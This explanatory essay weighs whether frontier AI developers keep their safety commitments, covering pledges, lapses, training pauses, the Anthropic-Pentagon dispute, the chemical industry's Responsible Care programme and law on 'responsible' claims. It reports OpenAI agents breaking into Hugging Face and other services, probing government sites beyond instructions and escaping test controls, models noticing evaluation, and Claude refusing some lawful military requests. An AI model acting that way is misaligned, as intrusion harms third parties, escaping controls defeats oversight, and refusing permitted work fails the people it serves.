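In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February. METR's list of twelve published frameworks includes frameworks from ten of these companies. The other two are from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original signatories.

The six missing companies are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR may have missed a document, and some of these companies may not consider their models advanced enough to need a framework. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline. The institute's reviewers found that Z.ai defers to Chinese regulation instead, while Mistral's leaders tend to play down the risks.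 Neither is a good excuse, because the companies already knew this when they signed.

The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause. It is hard to say whether this breaks the Seoul commitment, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. xAI has published thresholds but no procedure for deciding about release when a model crosses one, and the reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

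### Lapses and the reasons companies give for them

Companies themselves have disclosed some of the best-documented lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic published a short list of ways it had failed to follow its safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without standard methods of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because its models were still well below the danger thresholds.

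The second lapse matters more than the three days, but Anthropic's explanation is reasonable if the models were so far below the thresholds that better tests would not have changed the result. Publishing the list also counts in Anthropic's favour, although a company chooses which of its lapses to publish.

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Within a year, the team's two leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that the team had been short of computing power and that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

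OpenAI could reply that the four years don't end until July 2027 and that other teams have carried on the work, but it has never published figures that would let anyone check. A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 is a small fraction of what it has now, so the promise should have become easier to keep, and OpenAI couldn't blame a shortage for missing the target.

OpenAI has also admitted a gap in its monitoring. When its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it was monitoring its internal coding agents and its most important training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It had prioritized the runs it considered riskiest, which was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

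In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson was unusually well placed to compare the reports with what happened inside the company. But outsiders can't easily check a judgement about culture against a written commitment, and people who resign are more likely to think badly of their employer than those who stay.

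Reviewers for the AI Safety Index thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. Google DeepMind published its system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the public could use the model. It also has no clearly identified body that can stop a release without needing executives' approval. The reviewers found that no company had run uplift trials on the flagship models under review, so there is only less direct evidence of how much those models help people do something dangerous.

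### Why costly promises tell us more

A list of lapses and achievements doesn't show whether a company is reliable, because some promises are much easier to keep than others. Suppose there is an even chance that a company is reliable, and otherwise it is an opportunist that keeps its promises only when it pays. The company then keeps a cheap commitment, such as publishing a policy. A reliable company would do this 95% of the time and an opportunist 90% of the time, so the chance that it is reliable rises only to

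(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51%.

Suppose the company keeps a commitment and loses a large contract as a result. A reliable company would do this 80% of the time, since even reliable companies sometimes give way, but an opportunist would do it 10% of the time. The same calculation gives an 89% probability that the company is reliable.

| Commitment | A reliable company keeps it | An opportunist keeps it | Chance the company is reliable if it keeps it | Chance the company is reliable if it breaks it |
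|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Costly | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

Keeping 39 easy promises, each independent of the others, would raise our confidence as much as keeping one hard-to-keep promise. We learn much more when a company breaks an easy promise than when it keeps one, because almost any company would have kept it. On these numbers, we learn more from Mistral's failure to publish a framework than from the ten companies' success.

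The most important number to estimate is how often a company with no interest in safety would keep the same commitment in the same position. This isn't always obvious from how much a company loses by keeping the commitment, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, after negotiations failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which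 barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one of the designations was unlawful. The law behind it mainly concerns adversaries who might sabotage government systems, and she found that the government had not justified treating Anthropic as such an adversary.

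On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a second, broader law that covers anyone able to disrupt or manipulate the technology. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed.

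The court also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its views. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the majority concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused the contract terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had interpreted the word "manipulate" too broadly. The panel delayed the ruling's effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems, but other parts of the government can still use it.

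Both sides had a point about reliability. The Pentagon needs to know that a model will do a lawful task when an officer asks, and according to the court record, Claude refused some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. People worried about surveillance need to know that Anthropic will keep its limits when a powerful customer objects. Anthropic stayed dependable to everyone else by keeping those limits, which made it less dependable to the Pentagon.

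The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about these two uses. Anthropic lost a contract and access to an important market, and kept to its position after the government had shown what it was prepared to do. An opportunistic company might have refused at first to please its staff and civilian customers, many of whom presumably admired the decision, but it would probably have looked for a compromise once the designation began to threaten its business with military contractors.

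The evidence is also narrow, because it concerns only two limits on military use. Anthropic defended those limits despite serious consequences, but in the same month that the dispute became public, it loosened its rules on catastrophic risk by dropping its commitment to pause when its safeguards fell behind. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would act if a dangerous model were ready and a rival were about to release one.

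It also doesn't settle whether Anthropic's military work was otherwise responsible. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. When journalists pressed Dario Amodei, he said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. He may be right, and Anthropic never promised to keep Claude out of every military operation. But if Anthropic doesn't know how the military used Claude, it can't easily know whether the military respected its limits.

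### Pauses and withheld releases

Pausing training takes time, which frontier developers say is what they can least spare. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tested and strengthened the security of its research systems. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, but smaller runs and tests continued.

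OpenAI gave two reasons for pausing training for two weeks. One was an attack on Hugging Face in which OpenAI's models also broke into four other services that the company did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The other was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework requires safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as at release, so OpenAI did roughly what it had said it would.

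The company also said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the monitoring system detects a probable breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the run.

OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models for that reason. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

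A second pause followed in September. OpenAI had been reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that agents found developer keys at the Department of Education and posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The agencies said they had found no sign of damage or access to private information. Hours after disclosing the incidents, OpenAI stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

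An opportunistic company might well have paused in August too. OpenAI's models had just broken into other companies' computers, and another attack could have brought lawsuits and a harsh response from the government. If a reliable company would have paused 90% of the time and an opportunistic one 70% of the time, the pause raises our confidence that OpenAI is reliable from 50% to only 56%. The September pause is better evidence, because the incidents were less serious and OpenAI risked less by carrying on. It was also the second interruption in three months.

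Outsiders still have to take OpenAI's word for much of this, because they can't see which training runs stopped or how much work would otherwise have been done in those weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause, but by November it had announced its own delay of at least six weeks.

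Anthropic had also limited access to Mythos, the model whose delay Amodei has cited as proof of the company's restraint. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in software, including almost every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human help, in some cases for less than $50 each. By restricting it, Anthropic gave up sales and reduced the chance that criminals would use it. The restriction also advertised the model's power, which would have suited an opportunistic company, but a wide release would probably have earned much more.

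A model isn't always off the market because its developer showed restraint. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards. Anthropic deserves credit for those safeguards, but it was the US Commerce Department that ordered the model suspended, within days of its release, on national security grounds.

### Changed minds and chosen cases

Dropping a commitment because of new information does not show that a company is unreliable. The change is more suspicious if it comes just as the commitment is about to become burdensome and the company offers nothing in its place. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a change is an improvement or the explanation is an excuse.

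Anthropic publishes its policy changes and some of its lapses, so critics can find more to complain about than they can at a company that changes its policy quietly. If they count only known lapses, they will punish companies for being honest about them.

Critics and companies also choose their examples. Suppose a company has made 100 promises and kept 90. A critic could publish a damning list of the ten it broke, and the company could publish an impressive list of ten it kept. Both lists would be accurate, but neither would show that the company kept 90 of the 100.

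Wang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by asking the same 30 questions about every company, though they worked out some of the criteria as they scored. But any count of kept promises favours companies that make only vague or easy ones, so it helps to look separately at promises that require a sacrifice, including those the company broke.

Companies could make it much easier to check whether they have kept their commitments. Anthropic publishes a page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. They also suggest that companies report six months after making a commitment and say what they changed because of it. If a company also estimated in advance what it would have to spend or give up to meet each commitment, outsiders could tell which ones had been hard to keep.

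## What happened when the chemical industry called itself responsible?

AI companies rarely publish what their safety promises cost them, and nobody can measure directly whether the promises make a catastrophe less likely. Researchers have had more data on the chemical industry. American chemical companies began a voluntary safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s. The law required companies to report their toxic emissions, so economists could compare members with companies that stayed out. Members were no better at cutting pollution and may have been worse, but they may have had fewer accidents.

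### From Bhopal to Responsible Care

On December 3, 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The next year, gas leaked from the company's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Americans also blamed the rest of the chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

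A careful company couldn't escape the industry's reputation on its own. In *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study written to draw lessons for AI standards, von Knebel reports that Dow measured public opinion around its Canadian plants. People within six kilometres had specific views about Dow, while people further away judged it by the industry's reputation. A Dow vice president, whom Barnett and King quote in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, said that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Von Knebel adds that companies also hoped to get ahead of stricter laws.

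The programme began in Canada, where members agreed to a verification process and to publish their emissions of individual chemicals, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care timeline*. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the idea in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. At first, the American version didn't require verification by anyone outside the company.

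The association test-marketed every part of its publicity campaign. It chose to emphasise a "commitment to improve performance" because polls and focus groups had shown that this was the industry's strongest message.

### What members signed

Companies had to accept Responsible Care to belong to the association. They signed up to ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of chemicals and relations with neighbours.

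The codes set out what companies had to do but included no targets for the results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that members at first had no deadline, and that only the consultant who added up the grades knew how any one company was doing. In 1996 the association's board told members to finish by the end of 1999 and let one of its committees see which companies were behind. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association never expelled any. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often limits how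 far competitors may punish each other.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database of toxic chemicals released by American plants. It covered more than 95% of the chemical industry's production. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 were by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol.

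Large plants pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. To allow for this, King and Lenox calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type.

King and Lenox then found that this figure fell more slowly from year to year at members than at non-members. The gap was small, at about 6% of a standard deviation a year, but statistically significant in their main analysis. It was no longer significant when they compared each company only with itself over time, though that check is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

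They also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members sped up their yearly cuts in toxic emissions by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about two. Non-members may have sped up more because the programme drew critics' attention to them. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts while falling behind companies that had made no commitment.

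The companies chose whether to join, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. If those whose pollution was hardest to reduce were the keenest to join, members would look bad even if the programme was helping them. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if Dow is under pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it would have to do much of what Responsible Care requires anyway, so it is more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with otherwise similar ones owned by non-members should isolate the effect of membership.

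The 2013 published version of the study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by an average of 4% a year, so an increase of that size would offset nearly four years of cuts.

This method could also mislead, because a company under pressure in New Jersey might move its dirtiest work to Louisiana, which would raise pollution there whether or not the company had joined. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, gave a different estimate. It found a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the calculation. The finding that members did no better is therefore more secure than any estimate of how much, if at all, joining increased pollution.

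### Why a label can attract the wrong companies

King and Lenox found that members were typically bigger and better known than other chemical companies, but also dirtier than others making similar products. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the companies that gain most from a label may be the ones that least deserve it.

Suppose the label is worth $5 million a year to a dirty company that fears lawsuits, but only $1 million to a clean one that nobody is suing. If membership costs $1.5 million a year in fees and paperwork, only the dirty company joins. It then has to decide whether to spend another $3 million a year on reducing its pollution. If q is the chance that it will lose the label for not doing so, the spending pays off only if

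q × $5 million > $3 million,

or if q is above 60%. Since the association had never expelled anyone, q was close to zero.

Dirty companies may have had better reasons for joining. They had the most to learn from the association's workshops, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to avoid being linked with them. But a programme that admits dirty companies to help them improve shouldn't let them use its label as proof that they have improved.

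Members could also free-ride on a reputation that other members had earned. Barnett and King studied share prices in the days after 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. After Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of the others more than it had before. This effect weakened once Responsible Care began, and their results suggest that accidents at member companies in particular became less damaging to the rest of the industry. Every company benefited, including those that had changed nothing. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem rather than fixing it.

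A third explanation is decoupling, in which a company formally adopts a policy but carries on as before. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized members that found four kinds of response. "Drifters" said the programme had little effect beyond making them document what they already did, while "promoters" used it mainly to advertise. "Adopters" involved their designers and product managers, and "leaders" put significant money and senior managers' time into it. All of them had signed the same codes, so outsiders could not tell from the label which kind of company they were dealing with.

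Decoupling wasn't complete even at the weaker companies. All 16 had begun to audit the safety of the firms that transported their chemicals, and a few had stopped using distributors that fell short. Distributors responded by setting up a stricter programme of their own, partly so that they would face one audit instead of a different one from each supplier. Their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part, and later nine more for refusing site inspections. Nash suggests that such codes may work best when large companies impose them on the firms they do business with, because the large companies can take their business elsewhere.

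### The case for the programme

Responsible Care was meant to reduce accidents as well as pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that had killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimate that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants owned by members, a 69% reduction.

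That figure is hard to take at face value. Members' plants had more accidents than others, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The estimate implies that without the programme they would have had 4.31, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. The result is also significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than researchers usually require. Comparing members' plants instead with non-members' plants that were about equally likely to be in the programme gives a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that would save about $180 million a year.

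Finger and Gamper-Rabindran convincingly explain why the programme might have reduced accidents but not pollution. Preventing accidents lowers a company's insurance and legal costs, and companies can do much of it by getting managers to pay attention. Responsible Care did that by making chief executives sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings. But reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and companies gained little from cutting emissions that the law still allowed. If this is right, the programme mostly helped companies do things that were already in their interest.

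In *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025), the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, published its own figures for how its members' emissions and energy use had changed since 2017. Greenhouse gas intensity had fallen by 14%, energy intensity by 5%, sulphur oxide intensity by 39% and nitrogen oxide intensity by 15%. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants had fallen by 6%.

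Apart from the last, these figures measure emissions or energy relative to output. If output grew by 20% while greenhouse gas intensity fell by 14%, total emissions would still rise by about 3%. The Council also doesn't say how non-members did over the same years, and that comparison proved important in the 1990s. On safety, the Council does say that its members' rate of worker safety incidents is almost three times better than the rate for the chemical business overall. This is encouraging, but it doesn't separate the effect of the programme from differences between companies that join and those that don't.

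### Did outside certification change the outcome?

The association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002. The programme's vice president told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously. Andrew King later credited the industry, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, with changing the programme's leadership, bringing in outside verification and designing a way to discipline companies that didn't comply, after some initial resistance. He also cited 2005 research that found members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

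From 2005, members had to hire independent auditors, with first audits due by the end of 2007 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2013 draft). The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress towards them, not that it had reached any particular level of pollution.

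The version published in 2019 covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It compares the change in emissions at members' plants after certification became compulsory with the change at other plants over the same years. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

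These results don't prove that certification was useless. About half of the members had already gone through a voluntary check by 2000, so the new requirement may have changed little for them. By 2002 the law also covered 75% of what Responsible Care originally required, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for any voluntary scheme to add. But the simplest explanation is that the auditors checked a company's system for pursuing its goals, which can be excellent even when the goals are too modest.

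### What carries over to AI

Under AI safety frameworks, as under the early Responsible Care codes, companies mostly set their own targets and judge their own progress. Outside audits would improve on this, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that their value depends on what the auditors examine. Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedures is close to the kind of certification that made no measurable difference to chemical companies' performance.

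Chemical companies shared the "responsible" label because the public couldn't tell them apart, but frontier AI developers sell products under their own names, and a company like Anthropic uses the word to distinguish itself from less careful rivals. That makes free-riding on a shared label less of a problem, but it doesn't prevent decoupling, where a company's practices diverge from its stated commitments.

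This research would be almost impossible to repeat for AI. Nobody can measure catastrophic risk the way they can measure chemical emissions. There are also only about a dozen frontier developers, and most have published a framework, which leaves few for comparison. Suppose five developers joined a programme that halved their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and five stayed out. Over ten years we would expect one catastrophe among the non-members and half of one among the members. No statistical test could detect that difference, and the evidence would arrive too late to be useful. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had data on 304 accidents and still got only a tentative answer.

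Smaller failures, such as AI agents breaking into computers they were told to leave alone, happen often enough to be counted. If every developer had to report them the same way, outsiders could at least compare companies, though a company with few small incidents might still be at risk of a large one.

Von Knebel draws a more hopeful lesson from the programme, that a voluntary scheme can start with light recommendations and become stricter over time. The programme's security code, which the association added after the attacks of September 11, 2001, helped prepare the way for government rules on protecting chemical plants from terrorists. But the association took about 16 years to go from the first codes to compulsory outside audits, and frontier developers expect their models to change radically in far less time.

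The nuclear industry may be a better model. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Like frontier AI, the industry had few companies, but regulation protected them from much of the competition that AI developers face. The institute also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its findings about a plant to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

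## Can the law hold a company to the word "responsible"?

No American regulator inspects AI developers as closely as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects power plants. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to how it describes itself must mostly rely on laws requiring companies to be honest with investors, customers and the public. Those laws work best against false statements of fact, and calling a company "responsible" is rarely a statement of fact on its own.

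### Why courts disregard most self-praise

A café that advertises the best coffee in the world is not legally liable to a customer who has had better. Lawyers call such a boast puffery, meaning self-praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. American courts treat much corporate talk of integrity as puffery too.

Cigna, a health insurer, published a code of ethics about the importance of acting lawfully and with integrity. It also told investors that it had policies for complying with the rules of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. In January 2016 the agency that runs Medicare found serious failings at Cigna and stopped it from enrolling new customers in some plans. Cigna's share price fell, and shareholders sued for fraud.

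The investors lost in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). The Second Circuit called Cigna's code of ethics a textbook example of puffery. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2019) quotes the court as explaining that "such generic statements do not invite reasonable reliance". Cigna's statements to investors were a little more specific, but they were surrounded by remarks about the many complicated rules it faced. Dorsey & Whitney (2019), another law firm, reports that the judges thought these remarks suggested "caution (rather than confidence)" about the company's compliance.

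According to Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud*, the shareholders argued that a reasonable investor would take Cigna's words as an assurance that it was obeying the law. The argument has some merit, since companies presumably publish such statements to reassure people. But if the court had accepted it, almost any company with a code of ethics could face a fraud suit whenever it broke a rule.

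The same court had let a suit go ahead five years earlier, in *Meyer v. Jinkosolar*. Jinkosolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, told investors that it had installed equipment to control pollution and had environmental staff on duty around the clock. Shareholders said the equipment was already failing to stop serious pollution when the company wrote this. Midpage's *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019) cites the case to show that detailed, specific descriptions of compliance can be grounds for a suit.

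A company can also mislead people with an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But investors may have a claim if the company didn't believe the opinion, or left out facts about its basis that would have changed how investors understood it. One of the court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

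Here is how these cases might apply to an imaginary AI company.

| What the company tells investors | What it knows | Could investors sue over the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| "We develop AI responsibly." | Its safety team is short of staff | Probably not, because the claim is too vague |
| "Outside experts test every model before release." | Two models skipped the tests | Probably, if the tests would matter to investors |
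| "We believe our filters are adequate." | Its own testers reported that they aren't | Probably, because it hid the basis for doubt |
| "Our filters could fail." | They have already failed badly | Possibly, because it presented a fact as a mere possibility |

"Responsible" therefore matters in court mainly when a company ties it to something checkable or uses it to hide something it knows. Even then, securities law compensates only people who lost money on shares. Someone who fell ill because a chatbot helped a poisoner would have to sue under another area of law, such as negligence.

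### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's safety claims gained more legal weight when the company went public in November 2026. The shareholders in the Cigna case needed evidence that the company had meant to deceive them or had been reckless. But under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for an important false statement in the document that registers its shares for sale, even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone.

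Anthropic was cautious in that document. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story, reports that 93 of the document's 335 pages list risks. Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee they will be right. If it fails to manage these risks, its brand and business could suffer.

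In an earlier draft, Anthropic gave one reason for the doubt, admitting that models may notice when they are being evaluated, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Anthropic also wrote that returns on its safety spending were unclear, though it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI.

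These warnings inform investors and also protect Anthropic from their legal claims, because an investor who has read that the safeguards may not work will find it hard to argue later that Anthropic promised they would. The protection is weaker if a company describes something that has already happened as a possibility. Anthropic avoided this in at least one case by describing how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations.

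Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on thezvi, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the pressure to reassure investors led Anthropic to understate its commitment to safety, whereas the usual suspicion is that companies calling themselves "responsible" overstate theirs.

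The word "responsible" also appears in Anthropic's legal purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Delaware, where most such companies register, makes this duty hard to enforce. Only shareholders, not the public that is meant to benefit, can sue over the balance the directors strike, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Judges will accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, and if a sensible person could have approved it. Directors who ignored safety completely might lose such a case, but those who considered a danger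 and accepted it would probably win.

### Can consumer law do more?

State attorneys general can act for people who own no shares. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta called the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct.

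In the complaint, Bonta says AI companies must develop their models "safely, transparently, responsibly, and in accordance with law". But the state doesn't need a court to decide what "responsibly" means, because it also makes a more specific allegation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents were escaping. This allegation resembles the claim against Jinkosolar because investigators can check it by finding out what the controls were and who was watching.

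OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards since July and published detailed technical and independent reports. The reply may help OpenAI argue that it wasn't unusually careless in the incident, but it doesn't address the charge that the company described its testing inaccurately. No court has ruled on either issue.

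The possible penalty depends heavily on how a judge counts violations. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. A defendant would owe $200,000 if the judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but $2.5 billion if a million customers were misled and the judge counted each customer separately.

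Other cases concern safety claims about the chatbot itself. In October, eight states separately sued OpenAI, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They said it had promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. OpenAI said that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for younger users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, then sent subpoenas to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency wanted marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. An investigator would compare the two to find claims the company knew were false.

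The European Union is stricter about vague praise, mainly when it concerns the environment. Directive 2024/825, which has applied since September 27, 2026, bans generic environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the seller can demonstrate excellent environmental performance. According to its preamble, a seller can't justify the word "responsible" by environmental performance alone, because the word also covers social matters.

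A developer that called its chatbot responsible because its data centres run on wind power could therefore be breaking the ban. The ban wouldn't apply to a developer that used the word because its model refuses to help with weapons, since that isn't an environmental claim. The directive also requires voluntary labels that promote a product's social characteristics to rest on a certification scheme or come from a public authority. A "Responsible AI" badge might count as such a label, but the directive's examples of social characteristics are working conditions, human rights, animal welfare and the like, and it would be hard to argue that they extend to catastrophic risk.

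The older EU directive on unfair commercial practices does cover AI products sold to consumers. It prohibits misleading claims, and it can also apply to a company that says it follows a code of conduct and then breaks it. The broken commitment must be firm and verifiable, so a company that says it "aims to" test its models carefully is at less legal risk than one that says it will. The breach must also be likely to affect what consumers buy.

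The 2024 directive's rule on environmental promises would suit AI safety better than its ban on generic claims. A company that advertises its future environmental performance must have a detailed public plan, with measurable targets, deadlines and resources. An independent expert must regularly check the company's progress, and the findings must be available to consumers. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could hardly advertise the responsible development of superintelligence without saying what it would do, by when and with what resources.

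### How California turns a policy into a duty

California's SB 53 applies to frontier AI directly. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first American law to regulate frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, leaves each company to write most of its own safety rules and requires it to follow them.

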